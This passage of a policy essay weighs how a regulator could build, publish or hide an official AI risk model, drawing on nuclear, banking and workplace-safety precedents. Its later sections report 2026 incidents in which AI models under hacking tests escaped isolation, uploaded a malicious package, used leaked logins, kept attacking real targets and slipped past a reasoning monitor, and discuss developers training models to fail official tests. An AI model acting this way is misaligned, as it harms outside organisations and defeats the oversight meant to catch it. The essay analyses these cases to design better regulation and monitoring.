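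Operators would prefer to send the NRC their results. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) explains that the NRC won't consider this because relying on results it has not verified would conflict with its role as an independent regulator. The NRC did consider running the operators' models itself. An unfinished staff analysis put the cost in 2019 at $6.5 million to $16.9 million, compared with $5.4 million to maintain its own. An earlier NRC study also found that the operators' 70 or more models were not standardised. Spain's nuclear regulator has been developing its own models for similar reasons.

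Some people in the industry consider the NRC's models too cautious. In January 2017, one operator asked the NRC to use the operator's model whenever it was more detailed, had passed peer review and differed significantly from the NRC's. This is fair if the extra detail is accurate. But if operators could request the switch only when it helped them, the selection problem would return. The lower of two independent, unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1 is typically 57 per cent of the true risk.

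The comparison also becomes less useful if the regulator resolves each difference by copying the operator's assumptions. The two models would agree more often, but partly because they shared errors. The NRC protects itself to some extent by treating the calculated risk as one consideration among several, and since 1999 it has rejected basing decisions on the numbers alone.

For AI, an agency could use its own model to determine whether the trigger applies and require developers to submit their internal models for comparison. A large gap between the totals would be weak evidence of a mistake, because with the errors assumed above, two independent and honest estimates differ by more than a factor of 16 about one time in twenty. The agency would learn more by comparing assumptions one by one, as in the reactor example.

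### Knowledge, speed and staff

Developers have advantages that an agency would struggle to match. They know how their AI models work, see attempted misuse every day and could revise an internal risk model within days of discovering a new kind of attack, whereas DHS needed 13 months to act on an error its own staff had found. Several separate models are also more likely to include a danger one official team overlooked. But these advantages help the public only if developers share what they learn, and a developer has little reason to publish a discovery that would raise its own risk estimate.

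An agency has no product to release, and it can combine evidence from all developers with intelligence that no company is allowed to see. These are good reasons to give it the final say on rare catastrophes, but only if it has people who can find its mistakes.

More money alone would not have prevented CFATS's early problems. DHS devoted about $442 million to the programme from 2007 to 2012, and it had 242 authorised full-time positions in 2012. But Congress had given the department six months to write the rules, and Beers told the House committee that the rush led it to hire some people whose skills did not match their jobs. The NRC's risk models cost much less. Its agreements with Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains them, were capped at about $11 million over almost eight years. That figure excludes the NRC's own staff, and reactors change far more slowly than AI models.

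An AI agency would need statisticians, software engineers, AI evaluators who can rerun developers' tests, and specialists in crime, cybersecurity and biology, some with security clearance. It would have to compete with developers to hire many of them. Expert panels would also take a lot of organising. At the cost and pace of SaferAI's human estimates, updating nine pathways every quarter would cost only $360,000 a year, but the agency would have to keep five or six panels running at all times.

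The people who build the official model shouldn't be the only ones who check it. A second team could rewrite the calculation from the published method and compare the results. Staff who discover an error also need a way to report it outside their chain of command. The law should set a deadline for telling the affected developers and the legislature about an error, since at DHS the decision to stay silent prolonged the error more than any difficulty in correcting it did.

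## Publishing the official model or keeping it secret

If the agency publishes its official risk model, outsiders can find mistakes in it much more easily. Developers can plan, because they know before a long training run which results would require them to add safeguards, and a court can check whether the agency followed its own method. But a developer that knows the formula can try to get a low risk figure without making its AI model any safer, and a criminal can learn which attacks officials fear most. Keeping the official model secret makes both harder, but then a company that has to pause a release can't tell whether the decision was a mistake.

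### What an agency could keep secret

The case for secrecy is much stronger for some parts of an official risk model than for others.

| Part | What publication makes possible | How someone could misuse it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Outsiders find wrong answers | Developers train a model to fail them; attackers copy the methods | Secret until retired |
| Input specification | Developers and auditors repeat the measurement | Little misuse | Public |
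| Conversions | Researchers find errors and propose better figures | Developers lower whichever score is cheapest to lower | Usually public |
| Limit and trigger | Developers plan, voters object | Developers stop just below the line | Public |
| Pathways | Likely victims prepare, researchers find gaps | Attackers learn which plans look promising | Public outline, restricted detail |
| Harm parameters | Researchers check the totals | Attackers learn which targets matter most | Public totals, restricted data on named targets |

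Testers usually hide tasks to stop developers from training on the answers. Under an official risk model, developers want low scores, so a developer that had the tasks could train its AI model to fail or refuse them while keeping the same skills on other tasks. Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks could also expose this, but the tests would have to be large. If a model scored 45 per cent on public tasks and 65 per cent on hidden ones, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors with 40 tasks of each kind, and about 4 with 200.

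Publishing the formula that converts measurements into a risk estimate does little harm if the formula is right and the measurements are honest. A developer can then lower its estimate only by lowering the risk, which is what the agency wants. For instance, a developer that banned suspicious accounts sooner to stay under the trigger would make its product safer. Publication does harm when the formula is wrong, because developers will look for the error and exploit it. But it also lets outside readers see the error, and they are the people most likely to report it.

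### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept much of its official stress-test model secret for years and has now published it. The tests estimate how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession. According to *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), banks submit up to 17 sets of data a year. The Fed writes a hypothetical recession and runs the data through 21 models of its own, which project losses, income and capital over nine quarters. It assumes a bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so no bank can pass by planning to lend less. Under the Fed's principles, the projections must be independent of the banks' own and comparable between banks.

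Since 2020, the results have determined part of each bank's capital requirement:

*stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends*

Suppose a bank starts with capital of 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, falls to 9 per cent in the test, and plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent. It then needs a buffer of 3.5 per cent on top of the ordinary minimum. This arrangement is close to the official design for AI, because the firm supplies the data and the regulator supplies the assumptions.

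The Fed published the recession scenario every year but disclosed only part of its models. From 2019 it described their structure and main variables, and gave the loss rates for some sample loan portfolios. A bank could not calculate its own result from this information.

### Why the Fed kept its models secret

If the official model is public, banks can shift towards assets whose risk it underestimates. Suppose it assumes recession losses of 4 per cent on one kind of property loan, when the true figure is 10 per cent, and correctly assumes 6 per cent on another kind. A bank that moves 100 from the second kind to the first cuts its official loss from 6 to 4 but raises its real loss from 6 to 10. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, gave this reason for secrecy in a 2016 speech quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Banks practised similar arbitrage under the public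 Basel weights.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows mathematically that secrecy can also do harm, because a bank that can't see the regulator's model may turn down loans it knows to be good, for fear that the regulator will misjudge them. The regulator can sometimes fix this by making the test easier while keeping the model secret. But revealing the model is better if banks differ greatly and all face the same pass mark, because an easier test that reassures the cautious banks also encourages the reckless ones.

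This result favours publishing the formula, because AI developers also differ greatly and an official limit on harm would be the same for all of them. But the theory leaves out criminals who might read what is published, so it gives no reason to publish the test tasks or the details of an attack.

A second worry is what the Fed calls "model monoculture". Once banks know the official formula, their own risk models become less useful for predicting how much capital they need, so banks may neglect those models or simply copy the Fed's. They may also all buy the assets whose risk the Fed's model underestimates, and then suffer losses together. Similarly, AI developers could all remove the abilities that the official tests measure and keep the dangerous ones that the tests miss.

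Hiding the formula would not fully prevent this. *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017) analyses a regulator that publishes imperfect results about banks' health. To avoid a bad result, banks choose whatever the regulator considers safe, and the system becomes less diversified. Banks also work out much of a secret model. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* describes them forecasting the scenarios and reverse engineering the models, and argues that they can't resist doing so because they are under pressure to earn more on their capital.

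### The banks' lawsuit and the Fed's reversal

On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would propose disclosing its stress-test models. The next day, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and three other business groups sued it in a federal court in Ohio. They wanted public comment on the design of the tests and did not ask the court to abolish them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024). In their complaint, Banking Dive reported, the groups described the models as "adopted in secret". They argued that banks had to hold extra capital to guard against unexplained changes in the results, instead of lending the money to small businesses.

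*Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reported that the two sides paused the case in May 2025, after the Fed agreed to disclose the models. This put off a ruling on whether the law required disclosure. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

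In October 2025 the Fed published its models' equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to do this every year, to invite comments on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models, and to respond to comments before making those changes. In its analysis, the Fed admitted that this could encourage gaming and make the tests slower to cover new risks, but it judged the benefits greater.

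The Fed also proposed two changes to make the tests harder to game. It would test banks on their balance sheets from September 30 instead of December 31, so that it could publish the draft scenarios once banks could no longer adjust those balance sheets. For banks that trade heavily, it would pick the date of the tested positions from a full year instead of a five-month window, so a bank trying to look safer would have to do so all year.

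In *Federal Reserve Must Strike Right Balance*, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, welcomes many of the Fed's earlier transparency measures but opposes releasing the formulas themselves. It argues that banks would game them and do less risk analysis of their own.

### Where the stress tests stand in late 2026

In February 2026 the Fed kept every bank's capital buffer unchanged until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Governor Michael Barr dissented. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), he called the frozen buffers outdated and argued that public comment was causing the tests to stagnate. He also objected that the Fed had changed its models in ways that made the test milder.

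The Fed still ran the 2026 test. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any year since the 2020 reform. This is poor evidence of gaming, because the result could reflect stronger banks or the changes that Barr criticised, and banks had less to gain from a good result with the buffers frozen. It may take several years to tell whether publication has made banks take more hidden risk.

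*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026. The Fed will now publish its scenarios for comment every year. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that banks that trade heavily will face two hypothetical market crashes each year, and that the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss. Barr, who cast the only vote against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a former Fed official, wants the Fed to stop using the tests to set capital requirements and keep them as a flexible way to find weaknesses.

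From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results. It expects its reforms to cut the yearly changes in capital requirements by about half. Averaging should have that effect if results vary independently around a steady level. But if risk really rises, the increase will take two years to have its full effect. Averaging would work badly for AI. If a new model scored 70 and its predecessor 40, the average would be 55, which is about the trigger level in the earlier invented example, even though the new model is well above it.

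### Executive Order 14409

The United States has chosen to keep its first official threshold for frontier AI secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, makes this determination after consulting other officials.

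The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early. The order prohibits using this part to create a mandatory licence or approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the framework the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

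This is an official capability threshold rather than a risk model, because the order requires no estimate of how many people would misuse a covered model, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do. The NSA may have made such estimates in secret. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside it. Because the designation depends only on capability, a model with excellent safeguards would get the same designation as one with none if they could hack equally well. The designation also does not oblige a developer to add safeguards or pause, so it lacks the legal force this design requires of a trigger.

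CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but gave no details. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also did not publish the framework itself, which is unclassified, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. They are the companies most able to game the framework, so keeping it from the public does little to prevent gaming. In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration how much the industry had influenced the still-unreleased framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

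On October 15, 2026, a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter giving it 120 days to settle a framework for how the government should handle advanced AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force will commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and build a system for companies to report incidents. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The deadline is in mid-February 2027, and as of early December 2026 the framework does not appear to have been published.

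### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. This is the Federation's reading of the order, whose wording is clear about the threshold but less clear about individual models. Nobody outside the responsible agencies has the access and expertise to catch an error. The Federation also objects that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a status that gives a company early access to the most capable models.

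The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

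This would make the assessment more independent of developers than of the government. The research centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to contradict it. An agency could reduce this problem by having a body outside the department choose the assessors, and by publishing how often the assessors disagreed with the NSA and whose view prevailed.

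Security is a good reason to classify part of the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A realistic hacking test may need unpatched software flaws or techniques that American spies still use. Publishing the test would reveal these to criminals and foreign governments, and would let rival developers train their models on it.

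That argument is much weaker for the threshold. Suppose the government announced that the framework covers any model that solves more than 60 per cent of the secret tasks. An attacker who had never seen the tasks would learn very little. Developers might stop at 59 per cent, but they could probably find a secret threshold anyway, because the framework lets them ask whether a model is covered. If a developer could submit several versions of a model and its own test closely tracked the official one, each answer would let it halve the threshold's possible range. Seven answers would narrow a range of 100 points to less than one. Real tests would match less closely, so the developer would need more answers, but the agency should still limit how often a developer can ask.

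The Fed, like the NSA, writes and applies its own standard. The banks could challenge this because the results bound them, and they sued under the law on how federal agencies make rules. The AI framework is voluntary, and the order says it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If Congress made a secret threshold binding, developers would probably sue as the banks did. But judges tend to be more cautious about ordering the release of classified material, and they would have no ruling from the bank case to guide them.

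### Designs between full publication and full secrecy

The most promising compromise is to publish the formula but hide the tasks. Exam boards similarly publish the syllabus, the marking rules and old papers, but not the next paper. An AI agency could publish the limit, the equations, the conversions and a few sample tasks. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden tasks in advance, so it could later show that it had not swapped them after seeing a model's results. Developers could then plan and researchers could check the arithmetic, but neither could check the hidden tasks for wrong answers.

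Cleared outside reviewers could do that, though a few people will miss errors that a crowd would find. If each reader has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a mistake, independently of the others, five reviewers have a 41 per cent chance of catching it and 50 public readers have a 99.5 per cent chance. The agency could test its reviewers by planting errors, as SaferAI did with its baseline figures. Reviewers should also be able to report to the legislature, because staff at the Department of Homeland Security kept quiet about a known error in the chemical programme. If a developer appealed, a judge could read the secret record in private and let the developer's lawyers see it once they had security clearance.

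Delayed publication suits test tasks better than formulas. If the agency withheld a formula for a year, an error in it could affect decisions for that year before outsiders could object. With test tasks, a developer could register the exact version of its model before the agency chose the tasks, much as the Fed fixes the balance-sheet date before it publishes the draft scenarios. The agency could release the tasks once it had retired them and software makers had fixed any flaws they contained. However, a developer can train a new version after seeing the old tasks, whereas a bank can't change last September's balance sheet.

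Rotating the test sets limits what developers can learn from old tasks, but it uses up tasks quickly. Suppose the agency has 400 hidden tasks, tests each model on 40 and then retires those 40. Five developers submitting four models each a year would use 800 tasks, so the supply would last six months. Giving every model the same 40 tasks within a quarter would make the supply last two and a half years, but a developer that tested late in the quarter might hear about the tasks from one that had tested early.

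Using different task sets also makes scores harder to compare. Two models that would each solve 60 per cent of all suitable tasks would typically differ by about 11 points if they were tested on different random sets of 40 tasks. The agency could correct for differences in difficulty by running several older models on both sets. If the older models averaged 50 per cent on the old set and 44 on the new one, the agency could add about six points to scores on the new set. Some error would remain, because a new model may fail different tasks from the older ones.

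The agency could also spare clearly weak models the full test. Leitner and Williams found that some disclosure can be best even when a regulator can set the pass mark, for instance telling banks when it rates an asset as very safe. An AI agency could clear any model that scored below, say, 20 per cent on a public practice test. It could then give the hidden test to a random few of those models to catch developers that had trained their models to fail the practice test.

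How much the agency hides should depend on the pathway. For invoice fraud, it could publish nearly everything except the current tasks, because criminals already know how the crime works. For an engineered epidemic, even a list of the steps where attackers usually fail could help someone cause one, so the agency might publish only the limit, the final conversion from score to added risk, and the range of uncertainty. Developers would have to trust the cleared reviewers for the rest. They would have more reason to trust the reviewers if they could nominate one.

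## Hazards that the official model leaves out

An official risk model, whether public or secret, adds up only the pathways on its list. Suppose a developer's official figure is $60 million a year and the trigger is $100 million. Its engineers then discover a danger the model doesn't cover and privately estimate the added damage at $80 million. The developer still passes, and nothing in the calculation requires it to tell anyone.

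Risk analysts have a standard correction for missing causes, called a leak term. It is the chance that something happens by a route nobody has modelled. For two independent ways into a network, with chances of success *p₁* and *p₂*, the formula is

*chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)*

With the 30 and 40 per cent chances used earlier, a leak of 5 per cent raises the result from 58 to 60 per cent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

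An agency could add a similar allowance to every developer's total, say $20 million for all unlisted hazards, but this would have the same effect as lowering the trigger from $100 million to $80 million. The allowance would be the same for a developer that knows about an unlisted hazard as for one that doesn't, so the law has to deal with that knowledge separately.

### Four kinds of gap

Some hazards are well known, but nobody can put a reliable figure on them. The main example is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI model. Murray and colleagues point out that it has no baseline in the usual sense, because it can't happen without AI. Crime statistics are therefore little help in estimating it.

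Some of the omitted hazards are new pathways to harm. Experts suggested to Murray and colleagues that an AI agent might use an AI-driven worm to attack self-driving cars, which would combine a new attacker, a new target and a new method. SaferAI's twelve-month forecast, published in December 2025, mostly covered familiar attacks. In January 2026, an AI model under test broke into real systems without any criminal directing it, and its developer did not find out until August.

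A third gap occurs when two listed pathways make each other worse. Suppose an epidemic and a shutdown of hospital computers each have a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year. The epidemic alone would cause $10 billion of harm and the shutdown alone $2 billion, but both together would cause $40 billion because hospitals could not treat the sick. Adding the pathways separately gives an expected harm of $1.2 billion a year. If the events are independent, their interaction adds $0.28 billion. If criminals time their attacks so that half of all epidemics coincide with a shutdown, the interaction adds $1.4 billion, which more than doubles the total.

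Finally, some harm is slow or diffuse. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for job losses or bias, where there may be no single attack to break into steps. A trigger for one company's model is also poorly suited to harm that builds up over years from everyone's use of AI. Employment, consumer and competition law can deal with some of this harm, and a public body can at least track it.

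Developers' own policies don't fill these gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent. The scores cover only published commitments, so some companies may do more in private, and policies may have improved since. But OpenAI's and Meta's criteria for choosing risks excluded some hazards by design. A risk had to be measurable, which rules out dangers nobody can quantify, and its harm had to be instantaneous or irremediable, which rules out much gradual harm.

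### The 2026 containment incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Meta disclosed a breach on August 5, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google confirmed three breaches on September 18, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

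The Anthropic and Google models were doing exercises that required them to retrieve information from a fictional company's computers. They should have had no internet access, but mistakes in the set-up gave them access. Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one run and found login details in a public repository in two others. The fictional target shared its name with a real company. According to Google, Gemini stopped once it had established that the systems were real.

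The most serious of Anthropic's cases involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. But when Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

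A risk model built only on human misuse would have put the danger of these tests at zero. SaferAI's equation multiplies the number of attackers by factors such as their chance of success, and no person had set out to attack a real company. Strong safeguards on the public product would not have helped, because testers normally switch them off to measure what an AI model can do. A trigger that applied only at release would have come too late, since the damage happened during testing.

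An official model could increase this danger because it would require more hacking tests on unprotected AI models. The agency therefore has to count its own measurements as a source of risk.

### What a loss-of-control pathway would need

A pathway for accidents of this kind could use a different equation:

*expected yearly damage = test runs × chance that isolation fails × chance of a harmful action × chance that nobody stops it × harm*

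Suppose a developer does 100,000 hacking runs a year and isolation fails in one of every 10,000, exposing ten runs to the internet. Suppose also that monitoring stops half of the exposed runs in which the model acts harmfully, and that each of the other harmful runs causes $5 million of damage. The expected damage is then $20 million a year if the model acts harmfully in 80 per cent of exposed runs, and $7.5 million if it does so in 30 per cent.

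These two percentages come from Anthropic's tests on a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. An official conversion from such test results to real behaviour would be at least as uncertain as one for human attackers.

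The result of a single run can also be misleading. One of Anthropic's internal models stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns. The agency would need to repeat tests many times, varying the evidence about whether the setting was real and whether the target was off limits.

The chance that isolation fails is harder to measure because one mistake can affect many runs. In the invented example, suppose the developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of a faulty set-up that exposes 1,000 runs. The average is still ten exposed runs and $20 million in damage a year, but most years have no damage and a bad year has $2 billion. Companies may also share the same mistake. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the Google and Meta tests, confirmed that the problems behind the Gemini breaches had also led to incidents at other developers.

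The agency also cannot assume that monitoring works independently of the model's behaviour. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably in later tests, so the agency would have to test each kind of monitor separately.

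Adding "loss of control" to the official list would not have been enough by itself, because a hazard can be listed while the pathway that causes the harm is missing. Anthropic already tested for misaligned behaviour before release and had seen milder forms of it, but it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its boundaries.

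### How other laws cover unlisted hazards

Regulators in other fields have faced the same problem, and their laws offer several ways to cover what specific rules leave out.

| Device | What it covers | How authorities enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace general duty | Recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury | Citations and fines, with appeal to an independent commission |
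| US chemical-accident general duty | Extremely hazardous substances, listed or not, in any quantity | Inspections, orders and penalties |
| Pillar 2 in banking | Risks outside the minimum capital formula | Supervisors can require more capital |
| Structural robustness | Damage from causes nobody specified | Officials check designs and construction |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks beyond four named ones | The AI Office can demand evidence, restrict a model and fine its provider |

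The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the agency that enforces the Act, must also show that a feasible remedy exists. After a killer whale killed a SeaWorld trainer in 2010, OSHA cited the company under this requirement because the agency had no specific standard for working with whales. A federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, partly because SeaWorld's own safety procedures and incident records showed that the company recognised the danger.

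A drawback of that reasoning is that a company creates evidence against itself by studying a hazard carefully. But the reasoning also covers a developer that knows about a danger and still passes the official assessment. In a 1987 case involving General Dynamics, a federal appeals court held that an employer who knows a specific standard is inadequate may have to do more than the standard requires.

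Congress applied the same idea to chemical accidents in 1990. Operators have a general duty to identify hazards, run a safe site and limit the consequences of any release, even if a substance is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. In 2013, an ammonium nitrate explosion at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The agency's accident-prevention programme covered ammonia at the site but did not list ammonium nitrate. The general duty did not prevent the explosion, and such a duty does little good if inspectors never ask about it before an accident.

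Banking handles such risks through a regular review under Pillar 2 of the Basel rules. Banks must assess all their risks, including those outside the standard calculation, and supervisors can demand more capital. If a supervisor raises the capital requirement by 2 percentage points for the earlier bank with risk-weighted assets of 630, the bank needs another 12.6 of capital. In the euro area, a bank can ask for an internal review of the decision or challenge it in court.

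However, supervisors may not use their discretion in time. Silicon Valley Bank owned many government-backed bonds, which had low risk weights but lost value as interest rates rose. It failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found.

Pillar 2 is also hard to copy for AI because capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. Adding $30 million to a developer's official figure would not show which safeguard to build. Structural robustness in buildings is a closer match. In 1968, a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new tower block in London, blew out load-bearing walls, and one corner of the building collapsed from top to bottom, killing four people. The official inquiry blamed the design, which gave the floors above no other support once the walls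 were gone.

Britain then required taller buildings to survive local damage without a disproportionate collapse. Designers can tie the parts of a building together. They can also check how much would fall if each important support were removed, one at a time. Under current English guidance, the collapse should affect no more than 15 per cent of a floor or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, and spread no further than the adjacent storeys. If removing a support would cause more damage than that, the designer must make that support strong enough to withstand a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre.

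This check doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of the damage. An AI agency could apply it to tests by assuming that one barrier fails and checking whether another limits the harm. An auditor could, for example, give a test machine a route to a mock internet and time how long the developer takes to cut it off. A check like this might have exposed the danger in the 2026 tests even if no one had foreseen a duplicated company name.

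### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must then decide which of the listed risks are systemic, considering information about incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models.

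The Code requires developers that sign it to look further, but each developer decides what it has found. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, so some serious but local dangers will not qualify. For each systemic risk it identifies, the developer must do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, estimate probability and severity, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a description of this work.

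The Code is voluntary, so a company can try to meet the AI Act's requirements in another way. The act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives companies some reason to answer the AI Office's questions. But the office also needs people to look for hazards that companies miss. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that nobody at the office was responsible for following frontier developments, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

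### A residual obligation for AI

An official risk model could come with a residual obligation, a four-part legal duty that covers whatever the model leaves out.

The first is a duty to search for unlisted hazards. The developer would keep a register of every such hazard that its staff or outside testers raise, and record its reasons for dismissing any of them. It would also set aside part of its testing for open-ended work and search its logs for unexpected actions. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts with internet access, which is why the January incident went unnoticed until August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as severe. An auditor could test such a search with planted examples, the same way it could test monitoring.

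Developers should also have to report events such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, regardless of the cause, because companies may disagree about what the cause was. Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, then concluded in September that the models' behaviour had been misaligned. Developers should also report near misses and any unlisted danger that their own staff consider large enough to matter.

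Existing reporting laws show how much the definition of an incident matters. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. But California's law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

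The EU Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. Irregular says the affected developers knew about its problems by late July, but the public did not learn of the Gemini breaches until September. Google may have told regulators earlier, since reports under the Code go to authorities and need not be public. A prompt report should not by itself count as an admission of wrongdoing, so that the problem in the SeaWorld case is avoided. The Code already includes this principle. Hiding a known danger should carry a much larger penalty than reporting it.

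The agency would also need the power to impose temporary measures, such as disconnecting test machines or limiting how long agents run without supervision. As a precedent, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if workers face a grave danger from a new hazard, but it must then adopt a permanent standard within six months. Courts can block an emergency standard that goes too far, as the Supreme Court did in 2022 with one on Covid vaccination and testing.

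Finally, the agency should have a way to add the hazard to the official model. Each temporary measure would start a process that ends with a new pathway, a permanent direct safeguard or a published reason for doing neither. Otherwise, the agency could keep renewing temporary measures and never have to explain its figures.

### Whether this brings discretion back

A developer could reasonably object that an official model exists to stop officials and companies from arguing about assumptions case by case. Suppose two developers both have an official figure of $80 million, below the $100 million trigger. If the agency can still restrict one of them because of an unlisted hazard, a company that passes the official model can no longer be sure it may go ahead. Officials could also use the power against a company they disliked, or decline to use it against one they favoured.

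Without this power, however, somebody would still have to judge which pathways to list, and that decision would be hard to revisit when new evidence appeared. It would be better to limit the agency's discretion. The agency should have to identify a specific hazard, publish the evidence as far as security allows, show that the measure is feasible and likely to reduce the danger, and apply it to every developer in the same position. If one of the two developers has a second barrier around its test machines and the other does not, the agency would be treating them differently because of a fact that an auditor can check.

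Temporary measures should expire, perhaps after 90 days, unless the agency renews them with new reasons, and developers should have a fast appeal. These limits would not prevent every abuse, nor would they help when an agency is too timid to act, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were. The agency could therefore be required to answer each serious report within a fixed time, even if it decides to take no action. If the agency often needed temporary measures, that would be good evidence that the official model was missing too much.

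### Whether passing should protect a developer in court

A developer that passes the official model will want protection from later lawsuits. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof. Congress can go further and bar claims under state law. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that federal law barred many state claims over medical devices that regulators had individually approved. A year later, it allowed a state claim over a drug even though regulators had approved its label. The statutes differed, so an AI law should state how much protection it gives.

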